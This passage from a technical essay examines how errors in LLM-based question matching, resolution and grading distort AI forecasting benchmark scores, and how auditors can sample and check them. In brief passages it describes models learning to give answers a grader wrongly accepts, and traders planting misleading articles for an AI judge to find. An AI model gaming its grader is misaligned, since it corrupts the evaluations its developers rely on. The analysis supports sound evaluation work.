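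Kalshi's answers, which Kota used as the standard, aren't perfect either. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* reproduces an email in which Kalshi admits that it settled some American football markets incorrectly. Such mistakes are probably rare, but they matter more as resolvers improve. If 1% of Kalshi's answers are wrong, a perfect resolver scores 99%. If a resolver scores 96%, a quarter of its apparent errors could be Kalshi's mistakes.

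### Can models tell which markets will end in a dispute?

Wen and colleagues also gave models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones and asked which would end in a dispute. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57.0% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 54.1%, Qwen Max 47.3%, and GPT-4o 40.0%.

The researchers conclude that the wording of the rules doesn't play a decisive role and that disputes arise mainly from events. That goes too far, because a model may miss an ambiguity in the rules. GPT-4o's result also suggests that the rules contain some useful information. Its accuracy on 1,098 markets was 40%, far lower than bad luck would explain, and reversing all of its predictions would have given 60%, better than any model managed. Perhaps it flagged rules that looked vague, while many disputes were about sports, where the rules tend to be clear and the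 dispute starts because someone proposes the result too early.

Even Claude's predictions would be of little practical use. Claude flagged 34% of the disputed markets and about 20% of the undisputed ones. Only about 0.4% of the markets in the full dataset were disputed, so if Claude screened them all, fewer than one in 100 of the markets it flagged would be disputed.

### Matching answers to open-ended questions

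Some forecasting questions ask for a name or place instead of YES or NO. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) generated about 52,000 of these from news articles. One asks who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The article used to write the question also supplies the answer, so no resolver has to search for it later. But a model has to judge whether a forecaster's answer means the same as the one from the article, for example whether "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton".

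Chandak and colleagues used one grader, Qwen3-4B, during training and another, Llama 4 Scout, for the final tests. The two agreed on about 97% of answers, and they were accurate in at least 95% of manually checked cases. A second grader is a sensible precaution because a forecaster may learn to give answers that its training grader wrongly accepts. The answers were easy to compare, since most had one to three words and none were numbers.

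A grading error costs a confident forecaster more. Each forecaster gives one answer and the probability q that it is right, and receives this score, where higher is better:

S = 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer matches, or −q² if it doesn't

When a grader fails to recognize a correct answer, it lowers the forecaster's score by 2q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave that answer. A forecaster who was 90% sure gets −0.81 instead of 0.99. At 10% confidence, the same error lowers the score by only 0.2.

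The rules for human graders in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) allow an answer to contain more than the reference but not less, so the answer has to entail the reference but doesn't have to be equivalent to it. This makes sense for grading, but it means a wrong detail can go unpenalized. If the event happened on 20 June and the reference just says "June", the answer "12 June" passes.

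Newer graders seem to be consistent on short answers. *SanSi* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 in October 2026 to grade answers to questions about short passages as correct, partial, wrong or hedged. A hedged answer named several candidates, one of them right. The model passed all 9,144 answers that were identical to the reference and failed all 499 that the researchers had moved to a different question. When they reworded the instructions and reordered the material for 500 pairs, its decision on whether an answer was correct stayed the same in 98.0% of cases.

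Those tests show that the grader handles obvious cases and usually repeats its verdicts, but they don't show whether it is right about difficult ones. *QuantEval* (2026) compared automatic grades with experts' grades on financial questions. The two sets of grades matched on more than 95% of fixed-form answers but only 88.5% of open-ended ones, where most disagreements were about whether two explanations meant the same thing. Forecasting answers are usually closer to the fixed-form kind, but a question about why a government fell or what a treaty will require would be harder to grade.

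### What the platforms use

The large platforms still seem to rely mostly on people for questions that require judgment. At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events meet the criteria, according to Astral Codex Ten. Kalshi also has an AI agent called Harrison, which runs on Claude, but The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts* describes it as a tool for finding problems in contract wording. If it works, it should prevent some disputes.

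Polymarket still used proposals and challenges in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that traders had challenged two proposed YES answers to a question about bitcoin wallets that a data company attributes to the currency's unknown inventor. UMA's bot was only shadowing human proposers in July 2025. In August 2025, UMA began letting platforms limit who can propose answers, which it says reduces premature and low-quality proposals.

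Polymarket resolves some markets automatically, but without a language model. Its 5- and 15-minute cryptocurrency markets use price data from Chainlink. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* says the company is building a hybrid system for more subjective questions. A Metaculus question about whether AI would be resolving the platform's questions in 2025 resolved NO. In Metaculus' *When will an AI program be better than humans*, forecasters give a 70% chance for 2030.

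The investment firm a16z crypto proposes naming a specific model as the judge before trading starts, so that nobody can change the rules or bribe the voters later. Traders could then test in advance how the model interprets the criteria. But they could also look for its mistakes, and someone with a large bet would have a reason to publish misleading articles for it to find.

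## What do these errors do to benchmark scores?

When a matching system merges two questions, it may record the same answer for both. The harm this does depends on how often the two answers would have differed.

### Copied answers

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the central bank will cut its rate by 30 June and a 55% chance that it will do so by 31 December. A system that treats the two questions as one and copies June's answer to December is wrong whenever the first cut comes between July and December, which has a probability of 55% − 30% = 25%. The error is always a false NO, because a cut by June also counts as a cut by December. If the copied answer is NO, it has a 25/70, or 36%, chance of being wrong.

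More generally, if two questions resolve YES with probabilities a and b, and both resolve YES with probability c, a copied answer is wrong with probability a + b − 2c. The table also includes two rival parties with 50% and 40% chances of winning an election.

| What the system does | Chance of a wrong answer | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Copies June's answer to December | 25% | False NO |
| Copies December's answer to June | 25% | False YES |
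| Treats the rival parties as opposites and reverses the answer | 10% | False YES |
| Treats the rival parties as equivalent and copies the answer | 90% | Both |
| Copies an answer to the exact opposite | 100% | Both |

Errors like these can favour a forecaster who misreads the question in the same way as the matcher. Suppose the matcher treats the December question as the same as the June one. A forecaster who overlooks the deadline and answers 30%, as if the question were about June, can then score better than one who gives the December question its true probability, 55%.

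| Forecast for December | Expected Brier score, correct answer | Expected Brier score, answer copied from June |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2475 | 0.2725 |
| 30% | 0.3100 | 0.2100 |

The copied answer gives the better score to the forecaster who overlooked the deadline. Adding more questions with the same flaw would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Randomly reversed answers

Other errors are closer to random, such as when a resolver happens to miss a report. Suppose a share e of all answers is reversed, whatever the question. A forecast that misses the true outcome by d should get a Brier score of d². If the recorded answer is the wrong one, the forecast misses it by 1 − d instead, so the expected score is:

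(1 − e)d² + e(1 − d)² = d² + e(1 − 2d)

With 5% of answers reversed, a forecaster who always misses by 0.05 scores 0.0475 instead of 0.0025, and one who always misses by 0.30 scores 0.11 instead of 0.09. The gap between them shrinks from 0.0875 to 0.0625, and about 95% of the better forecaster's score comes from the reversed answers.

The formula is simpler for calibrated forecasters, whose 70% forecasts, for example, come true 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who says p misses by 2p(1 − p) on average and has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so the average miss is twice the expected Brier score, B. Substituting 2B for d in the last term gives an expected score of e + (1 − 4e)B. If 5% of answers are reversed, the gaps between calibrated forecasters' expected scores shrink by a fifth. The order of those scores stays the same as long as fewer than a quarter of the answers are reversed.

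An expert who checked answers for Bosse and colleagues found that 2% were reversed. At that rate, the gap of 0.015 between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 would have been about 0.016 if every answer had been correct. This estimate is approximate because the models weren't perfectly calibrated. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved YES.

### Why hedging pays

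If the true probability of YES is q and a fraction e of answers are reversed, the recorded answer is YES with probability q + e(1 − 2q), which is closer to 50% than q is. A forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting this probability instead of q. With 5% of answers reversed, someone who believes an event is 99% likely should therefore say 94%.

The errors therefore make underconfidence look less harmful than it is and overconfidence look more harmful. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% should score 0.01 worse than one who says 70%, but the difference falls to 0.006 when 5% of answers are reversed. A forecaster who says 80% should also score 0.01 worse than one who says 70%, but that difference rises to 0.014. With these errors, telling the 60% and 70% forecasts apart would take about 970 independent questions instead of 340.

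Many platforms use a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The table uses −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome, so lower is better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* omits the minus sign, so higher is better. Each row of the table shows a forecaster who always gives the true outcome the same probability.

| Probability given to the true outcome | Brier, correct answers | Brier, 5% reversed | Logarithmic, correct answers | Logarithmic, 5% reversed |
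|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.346 |
| 99% | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.240 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.105 | 0.215 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.357 | 0.399 |

The forecaster who says 95% now does best on both scores, although the one who says 99.9% was closer to the truth every time. The top four rows have nearly the same Brier score. On the logarithmic score, the 99.9% forecaster does much worse than the one who says 90%. Their logarithmic score is half the 0.693 that anyone can get by always answering 50%, while their Brier score is only a fifth of what constant 50% forecasts get.

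One reversed answer can do more damage under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If an event is recorded as not happening, a 99% forecast gets a penalty of 4.6 and a 99.9% forecast gets 6.9. Metaculus caps the damage by limiting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. For moderate forecasts, such as 70%, a reversed answer does less damage under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score, relative to the score of a 50% forecast.

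Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, prove that hedging improves logarithmic scores even when few questions are near-certain. In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who knows them all raises any forecast below t to t and lowers any forecast above 1 − t to 1 − t. The best t is 2e/(1 + 2e), where e is the share of answers that are reversed. If 5% are reversed, the forecaster scores best by never going below 9% or above 91%.

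In that example, the expected score improves only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.545. Using the formula for the recorded answer to move every forecast slightly towards 50% would bring it to 0.543. Hedging matters more in question sets with many unlikely events, which are common in practice. If every event in a set has a 1% chance and 2% of answers are reversed, two-thirds of the recorded YES answers are wrong.

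### One wrong answer in a close contest

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

If a question resolves YES, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the bots' forecast and p is the professionals'. Suppose the professionals say 99%, the bots say 97% and the event happens. The bots should lose 2 points, but they gain 110 if someone records the answer as NO. In the spring tournament, which Metaculus scored on 99 questions, that one mistake would have moved the average by 1.13 points, compared with the professionals' lead of 1.25 points.

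If the summer comparison also had about 100 questions, the professionals' lead was only 26 points in total. One wrong answer could have created or erased that lead, even if the teams' forecasts on that question were as close as 50% and 56.5%, or 95% and 96.1%.

Metaculus reports that in the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average therefore depends heavily on the questions with the largest margins, where a wrong answer also affects the score most.

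Even if every answer were correct, the summer comparison wouldn't establish who was ahead, because the p-value implies a lead of only about 0.08 standard errors. The comparison would need about 600 times as many questions for a gap of 0.26 points to reach two standard errors. But adding questions wouldn't remove the effect of wrong answers, because their number would grow at the same rate. If 2% of answers were reversed, and one team typically gave the true outcome a probability of 91.1% while the other gave it 90%, the wrong answers would shift the gap by about 0.26 points.

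Wrong answers are much less likely to explain larger gaps. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question in the summer, and it would take many wrong answers, nearly all in the professionals' favour, to produce a gap that size. The best ten bots trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, and wrong answers are also unlikely to explain the bots' progress since then unless the error rate has risen enormously.

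Random errors usually shrink the differences between forecasters, which makes a finding of "no clear difference" more likely. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that leading AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. ForecastBench resolves many of its questions directly from databases, which probably keeps reversals rare. On a benchmark with harder questions and a less reliable resolver, apparent parity could be partly due to wrong answers.

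### When can errors change a ranking?

A reversed answer changes a forecaster's Brier score on that question by 1 − 2d, where d is the distance between the forecast and the correct answer. The gap between two forecasters' scores on the question therefore changes by twice the difference between their forecasts. If a share e of the answers is reversed, the errors can account for a gap of G in average score only if the two forecasters' forecasts on those questions differ by at least G/(2e) on average, with the apparent winner closer to the wrong answer.

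The table applies this to two gaps in the results of Bosse and colleagues.

| Forecasters | Gap in Brier score | Difference needed if 2% of answers are reversed | Difference needed if 5% are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 | 0.015 | 37.5 percentage points | 15 points |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 0.006 | 15 points | 6 points |

Gemini 3 Pro's lead deserves particular scrutiny because the model also resolved the questions. If it misread a question's criteria when forecasting, it may have misread them again when resolving, and its mistaken forecast would have scored well. But for this to explain its lead at a 2% error rate, its forecasts on the affected questions would have to be 37.5 points closer to the wrong answers than GPT-5's. That seems unlikely, especially since both models based their forecasts on the same research. The lead is probably real, though repeated misreadings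 may have inflated it.

GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini is less secure. Bosse and colleagues tested the ranking with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the original set and recalculates the scores. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini in 99.1% of the 10,000 samples, so the result doesn't depend much on which questions were included. But the bootstrap doesn't measure the effect of wrong answers, because every sample uses the same recorded answers.

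Paleka, Goel and colleagues note that many benchmark flaws may affect all forecasters alike and leave the ranking unchanged, but that some forecasters may benefit more than others. They say they have no proof that these flaws inflated any published claim. Their analysis of wrong answers is a mathematical example and doesn't measure how often real rankings change.

### Questions that count more than once

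Missed matches make a benchmark look more precise than it is, though they don't change the answers. The standard error of an average score is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of independent questions. Suppose a benchmark contains 500 questions, each in three differently worded versions, and a forecaster gives the same answer to all three. Someone who counts 1,500 questions will divide by √1,500 instead of √500 and get a standard error too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

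Missed duplicates don't change the average score, but they inflate the confidence in a ranking. If the 1,499 questions in the FutureSearch set had been about 500 questions that each appeared three times, the 99.1% confidence that GPT-5 ranks above GPT-5 Mini should have been about 91%. The spot check suggests that the set had far fewer duplicates than that, but it was too small to rule out a moderate number.

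Uneven duplication is worse. If a benchmark has 1,000 distinct questions plus 50 copies of another question about an election, its average score is about as precise as the average of 315 equally weighted questions. The copies give the election 50 times the weight of any other event, so a lucky guess about it can outweigh good forecasts elsewhere. Deleting 49 of the copies would make the average more precise.

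Near-duplicates have a similar but weaker effect. If each event has m questions and the correlation between their scores is ρ, the standard error is too small by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Karger and colleagues collect eight forecasts on each database question. If the scores of those eight had a correlation of 0.5, they would contain about as much information as 1.8 independent forecasts.

Half of the 1,000 questions in their original design combined two other questions from the same set. Forecasters gave a probability for each of the four possible pairs of answers, such as YES to the first question and NO to the second. If the recorded answer to an individual question is wrong, the recorded answers for two of the four pairs are wrong in every combination that includes it. A 1% error rate in the individual questions could therefore affect more than 1% of all recorded answers.

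A bootstrap can account for known duplicates by drawing whole groups of related questions at once. Metaculus instead gives less weight to some questions that are likely to resolve together. When Metaculus recalculated the spring 2026 results without these weights, the top ten bots were the same, but those in eighth and tenth place, which had very similar scores, swapped positions.

Related questions also reward gambling. In another example from Paleka, Goel and colleagues, a single hidden coin toss sets the chance of YES at either two-thirds or one-third for every question. A forecaster who doesn't know the result should say 50% every time, which gives an average logarithmic score of 0.69 (lower is better). Someone who always says two-thirds will average 0.64 if the guess about the coin is right and 0.87 if it's wrong. If at least one competitor bets each way and there are enough questions,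 one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. Competitors can gamble in the same way on fifty versions of one election question.

### Leakage between training and test questions

Developers train a model on some resolved questions and hold out others to test it. If a training question is equivalent to a test question, the model may answer from memory instead of forecasting. Suppose a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.149 was trained on equivalents of a tenth of the test questions and answers that tenth perfectly. Its score would fall to 0.134 even though it had not become better at forecasting. That improvement is as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

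Removing exact equivalents doesn't prevent all leakage. If a model learns in training that the bank cut its rate by June, the December question must resolve YES. If it learns that the bank made no cut by June, it should lower its December forecast from 55% to 36%. On average, knowing June's answer improves the best possible Brier score on the December question from 0.2475 to 0.161. A leakage check should therefore remove subsets and opposites too. A looser definition of a duplicate makes more sense here than when copying answers between questions, because a false merge removes one training question, while a missed match can inflate the test score.

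Splitting the questions by date is safer than relying on a matcher, but the choice of date matters. Suppose the June question opens in March and someone rewords it and asks it again in May. If the training set contains every question that opened before April, along with its answer, the model learns the answer to the May version. Requiring every training question to resolve before any test question opens prevents this leak, unless a test question was already settled when it opened.

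Even with a clean test set, answers can leak within the training data. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on a question about who will win an election and then on one about who will win the primaries. The election result reveals who won the winning party's primary, so the model gets a reward for recalling that result instead of forecasting. Training on the questions in date order prevents this leak, but the model has then always trained on the outcomes of the most recent events, so it only practises forecasting over short periods.

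### What false merges remove

A false merge that deletes a question usually has little effect on the precision of a benchmark score. Even if all 294 questions that the FutureSearch system discarded had been distinct and independent, losing them would have increased the standard error by only about 9%.

Which questions remain could matter more. False merges mostly remove questions that differ from another question only in deadline, threshold or source, and these questions test whether a forecaster notices such details. A forecaster who answers 30% to both the June and December versions of a question can look well calibrated if only the June version remains.

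Deletions can also change the share of questions that resolve YES. If a system always keeps the question with the earlier deadline, it keeps questions with a 30% chance of YES and deletes ones with a 55% chance. This improves the scores of forecasters who lean towards NO and of those who are good at near-term questions. Keeping a random question from each group avoids this bias but still loses the comparison between the two deadlines.

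### Training on wrong answers

A model trained to get good Brier or logarithmic scores learns to predict the recorded answers. If 5% of those answers are reversed at random, it scores best by keeping all its forecasts between 5% and 95%, even for events that are certain. Developers could undo this afterwards by converting each forecast f into (f − e)/(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate, but only if they know e and the errors are equally common for YES and NO.

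Wrong answers also affect confident forecasts the most during training. If a model forecasts 99%, one wrong NO pushes the forecast down as strongly as 99 correct YES answers push it up, under either score. A few wrong answers are therefore enough to stop a model from learning when near-certainty is justified.

Errors in one direction create a bias. Suppose a grader of open-ended answers rejected 5% of correct ones because of their wording and never accepted a wrong one. A model trained with the scoring rule of Chandak and colleagues would then score best by giving a confidence of 85.5% when its true chance of being right was 90%. If the grader missed some names more often than others, the model could also learn to avoid those names. That would look like a forecasting error, even though the model had only learned what the grader accepts.

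Systematic matching errors can teach a model to misread questions. If the training data regularly includes answers copied from questions with earlier deadlines, the model will learn to answer 30% to questions like the December one. If the test answers come from the same matching system, this mistake will improve the model's expected score from 0.2725 to 0.21. Its developers will see steady progress in training and testing while its forecasts for December become less accurate.

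## How can an auditor find these errors?

When the training answers and test answers contain the same mistakes, a benchmark's scores can't reveal them, so an auditor has to compare a sample of the questions themselves by hand.

### What to keep

An auditor can check only saved judgments. For each pair, a system should store the full text of both questions at the time of the comparison, including the resolution criteria, along with the prompt, the exact model version, the date and the complete reply. A question's rules can change later, and so can the model behind a name. The system should also keep all the questions it discards, because auditors need them to look for false merges.

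*Two Models of Event Finality* recommends separate identifiers for the event, each contract and each pair. If one platform lists three contracts on an election and another lists two, the contracts form six cross-platform pairs but concern only one event.

### Which pairs to check

Suppose a system starts with about 1,800 questions, which form 1.6 million pairs. The judge accepts 300 pairs as matches and rejects 6,000 near misses. It never sees the rest because the search doesn't retrieve them. The auditor samples each of these three groups separately, then multiplies the error rate in each sample by the size of the group to estimate the group's total errors.

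| Group | Pairs | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted matches | 300 | 150 | 6 false merges | 12 |
| Near misses | 6,000 | 200 | 4 missed matches | 120 |
| Never compared | 1.6 million | 300 | None | Anywhere from 0 to about 16,000 |

After weighting, missed matches are ten times as common as false merges, although false merges look more common in the raw counts. Precision is 96%, but the system found only about 71% of the true matches among the pairs it compared.

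The auditor should sample discarded questions separately and compare each sampled question with the one the system kept in its place. The system may never have compared the two directly if it chains matches, treating A and C as the same because both match B.

To weight the results, the auditor has to record each pair's chance of selection. *Better Retrieval, Limited Clustering Gains* (Qi, Li and Guo, 2026) did this in an audit of a system that matches company names. The audit checked all 14 identified false matches and only 30 of the 806,941 remaining non-matching pairs. All 30 pairs were of different companies, but the system could still have missed up to 77,000 matches.

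Near misses matter because a matcher's confidence can be badly wrong. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studied how to choose pairs for people to review, using 478,307 pairs of personal records with known answers. The researchers sorted the pairs into ten bands by the matcher's estimated probability of a match. The lowest six bands had average probabilities of 2% or less, yet they contained about a quarter of all true matches.

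Their results also suggest that weighting can go wrong. When they reviewed 23% of the pairs, their estimate of the overall match rate was off by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and when they reviewed 7%, it was off by 9.3 points. They attribute the larger error to the smaller sample, but that sample still had 34,263 pairs, and a simple random sample of that size would typically be off by only about 0.2 points. The average and largest errors over five repeats were also nearly identical, which suggests a bias rather than chance. An auditor should test the sampling and weighting on invented data with known errors before anyone starts reviewing pairs.

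### Sampling by question

Checking random pairs is a very inefficient way to find missed matches. In the set that Bosse and colleagues generated, the largest topic had 337 questions, which form 56,616 pairs. Suppose deduplication had missed 168 pairs of exact duplicates, involving 336 of the questions. Those would be 0.3% of all pairs, and a random sample of 15 pairs would contain none of them 96% of the time. An auditor who instead picked one question and searched for its duplicate would almost certainly have one to find.

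*How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) recommends this approach for databases. In its example, finding all ten records of one entity in a database of just over a million records identifies 45 matching pairs and 10 million non-matching ones.

An auditor could pick 100 forecasting questions at random and look for equivalents of each, using keywords, a different embedding model, and lists sorted by deadline and source. In a set of 1,499 questions, this covers about 145,000 pairs. If the searches find no equivalents, and would have found any that existed, then at most about 3% of all the questions have one. A group of five equivalent questions has five chances of being picked, so an auditor who is counting groups should count each sampled question from it as one-fifth of a group.

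The auditor also has to count merges between sampled questions and questions outside the sample. Suppose half of a system's merged pairs are wrong, and an auditor samples a tenth of the true groups and checks only pairs within the sample. The sample will contain a tenth of the correct pairs but only about a hundredth of the wrong ones, because a wrong pair is included only if both questions' groups were sampled. Precision will appear to be 91% instead of 50%. In a simulation, *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) found the naive estimate of precision "entirely uninformative", while an estimate that allowed for the sampling was highly accurate. Binette and colleagues warn that the bias can make the worse of two systems look better.

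Sampling by question can also show that a few badly worded questions cause most of the errors. On Polymarket, for example, eight ambiguous markets led to 1,469 invalid pairs. Rewriting such questions may help more than replacing the judge.

### Planted tests

A random sample may contain few pairs with opposite questions or different sources, so the auditor should also add pairs whose relation is already clear. The table starts from the question "Will the central bank cut its policy rate by 30 June?", with the bank's website as the source.

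| Change | Second question | Correct relation | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Will the bank lower its benchmark interest rate before 1 July? | Equivalent | "Different" |
| Exact opposite | Will the bank get through 30 June without cutting its policy rate? | Opposite | "Equivalent" |
| Competitor | Will the bank raise its policy rate, and not cut it, by 30 June? | Competing | "Opposite" |
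| Shifted deadline | Will the bank cut its policy rate by 30 July? | The June question is a subset of it | "Equivalent" |
| Changed source | Will a named news agency report by 30 June that the bank has cut its rate? | Partial overlap | "Equivalent" |

An auditor can give the judge each pair in both orders. Most of the correct answers stay the same after the swap, but with the shifted deadline, the subset changes from the first question to the second. A judge that calls the first question the subset both times has made at least one mistake.

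One base question is too few, since a judge might do well on questions about central banks and badly on questions about court cases. With 100 base questions, five changes to each, and each pair shown in both orders, the test takes 1,000 calls. Repeating the same 1,000 calls would show how many verdicts change by chance. At the price Pavani and colleagues give for comparing short records, all 2,000 calls would cost about a dollar, and probably a few dollars with full resolution criteria. The main cost would be having people check that the 500 planted pairs are correct.

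To get more questions that resolve NO, Paleka and colleagues had a model swap the key entities in a question while keeping its theme. The same technique could produce decoys. For example, swapping one country's central bank for another's creates a different question with nearly identical text.

The auditor should also add planted questions to the set before deduplication and see which ones the system removes, because giving planted pairs straight to the judge doesn't test the search that comes before it. The auditor should then take out any planted questions that remain.

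The results should show the share of correct verdicts for each kind of change, because an overall score depends on the mix of pairs the auditor chose. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) gives an example from company names, where 97.3% of the pairs in one group were true matches, compared with 10.2% in another. A system that called every pair a match would have an F1 score of 0.986 in the first group and 0.185 in the second, so the paper compares recall between groups instead. Planted tests still measure only how a judge handles each kind of change, not how often that change occurs in real questions.

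### Labelling by looking for a counterexample

Two people should label each sampled pair independently, without seeing the model's verdict. If the form just asks whether the questions are the same, each person will apply their own standard. It should instead ask them to describe four outcomes:

1. Only the first question resolves YES.
2. Only the second question resolves YES.
3. Both resolve YES.
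4. Both resolve NO.

If the reviewers think an outcome is impossible, they write "none" for it. Two questions are equivalent if both outcomes where their answers differ are "none", and opposites if both outcomes where their answers match are "none". The reviewers should mark far-fetched outcomes so that the auditor can calculate error rates with and without them. If an unclear word makes the relation impossible to determine, they should write down the word.

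An outcome that a reviewer describes is easy for someone else to check, but "none" may only mean that the reviewer didn't think of one. Comparing the two reviewers' lists gives a rough estimate of how many differences both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds a separating outcome for 20 pairs and the other for 18, with 15 pairs on both lists. The second reviewer found 15 of the first reviewer's 20, or 75%. If the second reviewer's 18 pairs are also 75% of all the real differences, there are 24 in total. The two lists cover 23 pairs, so both reviewers probably missed about one. The true number may well be higher, because people tend to overlook the same difficult cases.

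The audit by Qi and colleagues shows why reviewers need evidence that is independent of the labels they check. One reviewer, with AI assistance, checked 137 pairs and reached a verdict on 136, agreeing with the existing label each time. But for 107 of the 137 pairs, the reviewer cited only the company registry that had supplied the labels. Someone comparing forecasting questions should likewise work from the archived criteria, not from a model's summary of them. *Two Models of Event Finality* also proposes keeping reviewers from seeing the results that depend on their verdicts.

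### How many cases are enough?

The 3/n rule used earlier comes from the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is slightly too high for small samples. For the 15 clean pairs from FutureSearch's largest topic, the exact limit is 18%, or about 10,000 of the 56,616 pairs. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the auditor finds one error and about 6.3/n if the auditor finds two.

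Measuring an error rate takes more cases than ruling out a high one. For a margin of error w, the required number is:

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / w²

To measure a 2% error rate to within one percentage point, the auditor needs to check about 750 cases, or fewer if the whole group is small. Under the version of the sample-size formula that Lam and colleagues use, the 294 questions that FutureSearch discarded would need a sample of 212, so it makes sense to check all of them.

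The table is based on 13 minutes per pair, the average time Bosse and colleagues took to resolve a question by hand. That seems reasonable for reading two sets of criteria and looking for a counterexample, though many pairs will take much less time.

| Aim | Cases | Hours for one person | Hours for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out an error rate above 10%, if no errors turn up | 30 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Rule out a rate above 5%, if no errors turn up | 60 | 13 | 26 |
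| Rule out a rate above 1%, if no errors turn up | 300 | 65 | 130 |
| Measure a 2% rate to within one point | 750 | 162.5 | 325 |

The formula for the margin of error is unreliable in small samples. If an auditor finds two errors in 100 cases, the formula gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though an error rate can't be negative. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.2% to 7.0%.

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. If many of the sampled pairs involve the same question, the auditor should use clustered standard errors, which treat pairs that share a question as one group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that these standard errors come out too small when there are few groups. Sampling pairs from many different questions is therefore better than sampling many pairs from only ten.

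A model can label far more pairs than people can, and a human-labelled sample can help correct its results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes this correction using the share of true matches that the judge accepts, r, and the share of non-matches that it rejects, s. If the judge accepts a share a of all pairs, the estimated share of true matches is:

(a + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

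Suppose a judge accepts 3% of pairs, with r at 90% and s at 98%. The formula gives an estimate of 1.1% true matches among all pairs, so most of the accepted pairs are not matches. If s is 97% instead, the estimate falls to zero. Measuring s to within one percentage point takes about 750 non-matching pairs, so this method saves little labour when matches are rare. The paper's confidence intervals include the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample, which many evaluations leave out.

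### Merged questions that resolved differently

If two merged questions have different answers, either the match or one of the answers must be wrong. Checking for this takes almost no effort, but it only works if the questions were resolved separately. If the system copied one answer to both questions, the answers will always agree, even when the match is wrong.

The check misses every false merge where the two questions happened to have the same answer. The answers to the June and December questions in the earlier example differ only 25% of the time. An exception with a 2% chance of changing the answer would usually go unnoticed.

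Comparing answers can also produce many false alarms. If resolvers independently reverse 2% of answers by mistake, about 4% of correctly matched pairs will appear to disagree, or about 39 in 1,000. Adding 20 false merges like the June and December pair would produce only about five more disagreements. Most investigations would therefore find a resolver's mistake rather than a bad match, which is still worth knowing.

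Outcomes are even less useful for checking opposites, because questions about rival outcomes usually resolve differently, just as true opposites do. Checking only a model's low-confidence verdicts may not help either. In the study by Capponi and colleagues, the model that wrongly treated raising and removing tariffs on Canada as opposites gave a confidence of 0.95.

### Price gaps

Markets on equivalent questions should have similar prices, so a large gap is a reason to reread the rules. If a market with a June deadline trades at 30 cents and one with a December deadline trades at 55 cents, the difference is obvious. Small gaps are weak evidence of a mismatch, because they were typical even of the heavily traded markets that Gebele and Matthes matched.

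The direction of a price gap between two matched questions can be more informative than its size. If one question is a subset of the other, the broader question should always cost at least as much. Gebele and Matthes found that persistent gaps were mostly due to one platform's price being higher for most of the markets' lifetime. An unnoticed subset relation would produce the same pattern, so an auditor should first check pairs in which the same question is usually priced higher.

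Two questions can also have the same price even if they might resolve differently. The expected gap in price is the probability that only the first question resolves YES minus the probability that only the second does. In the New York temperature markets, for example, the expected gap is zero if the reading is as likely to be above the threshold only in Central Park as only at LaGuardia. Prices may also fail to reflect a rare exception, and most generated questions have no market. An auditor could instead compare a model's forecasts for the two questions, but a model that overlooks the deadline will give both the same forecast.

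### Disagreement between models

An auditor can cheaply run a second model over the same pairs and start with those on which the models disagree. The models may make the same mistakes, though, as the three resolvers in Kota's study did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors on multiple-choice questions were correlated, especially among more accurate models. Disagreement may therefore become a less useful warning as models improve.

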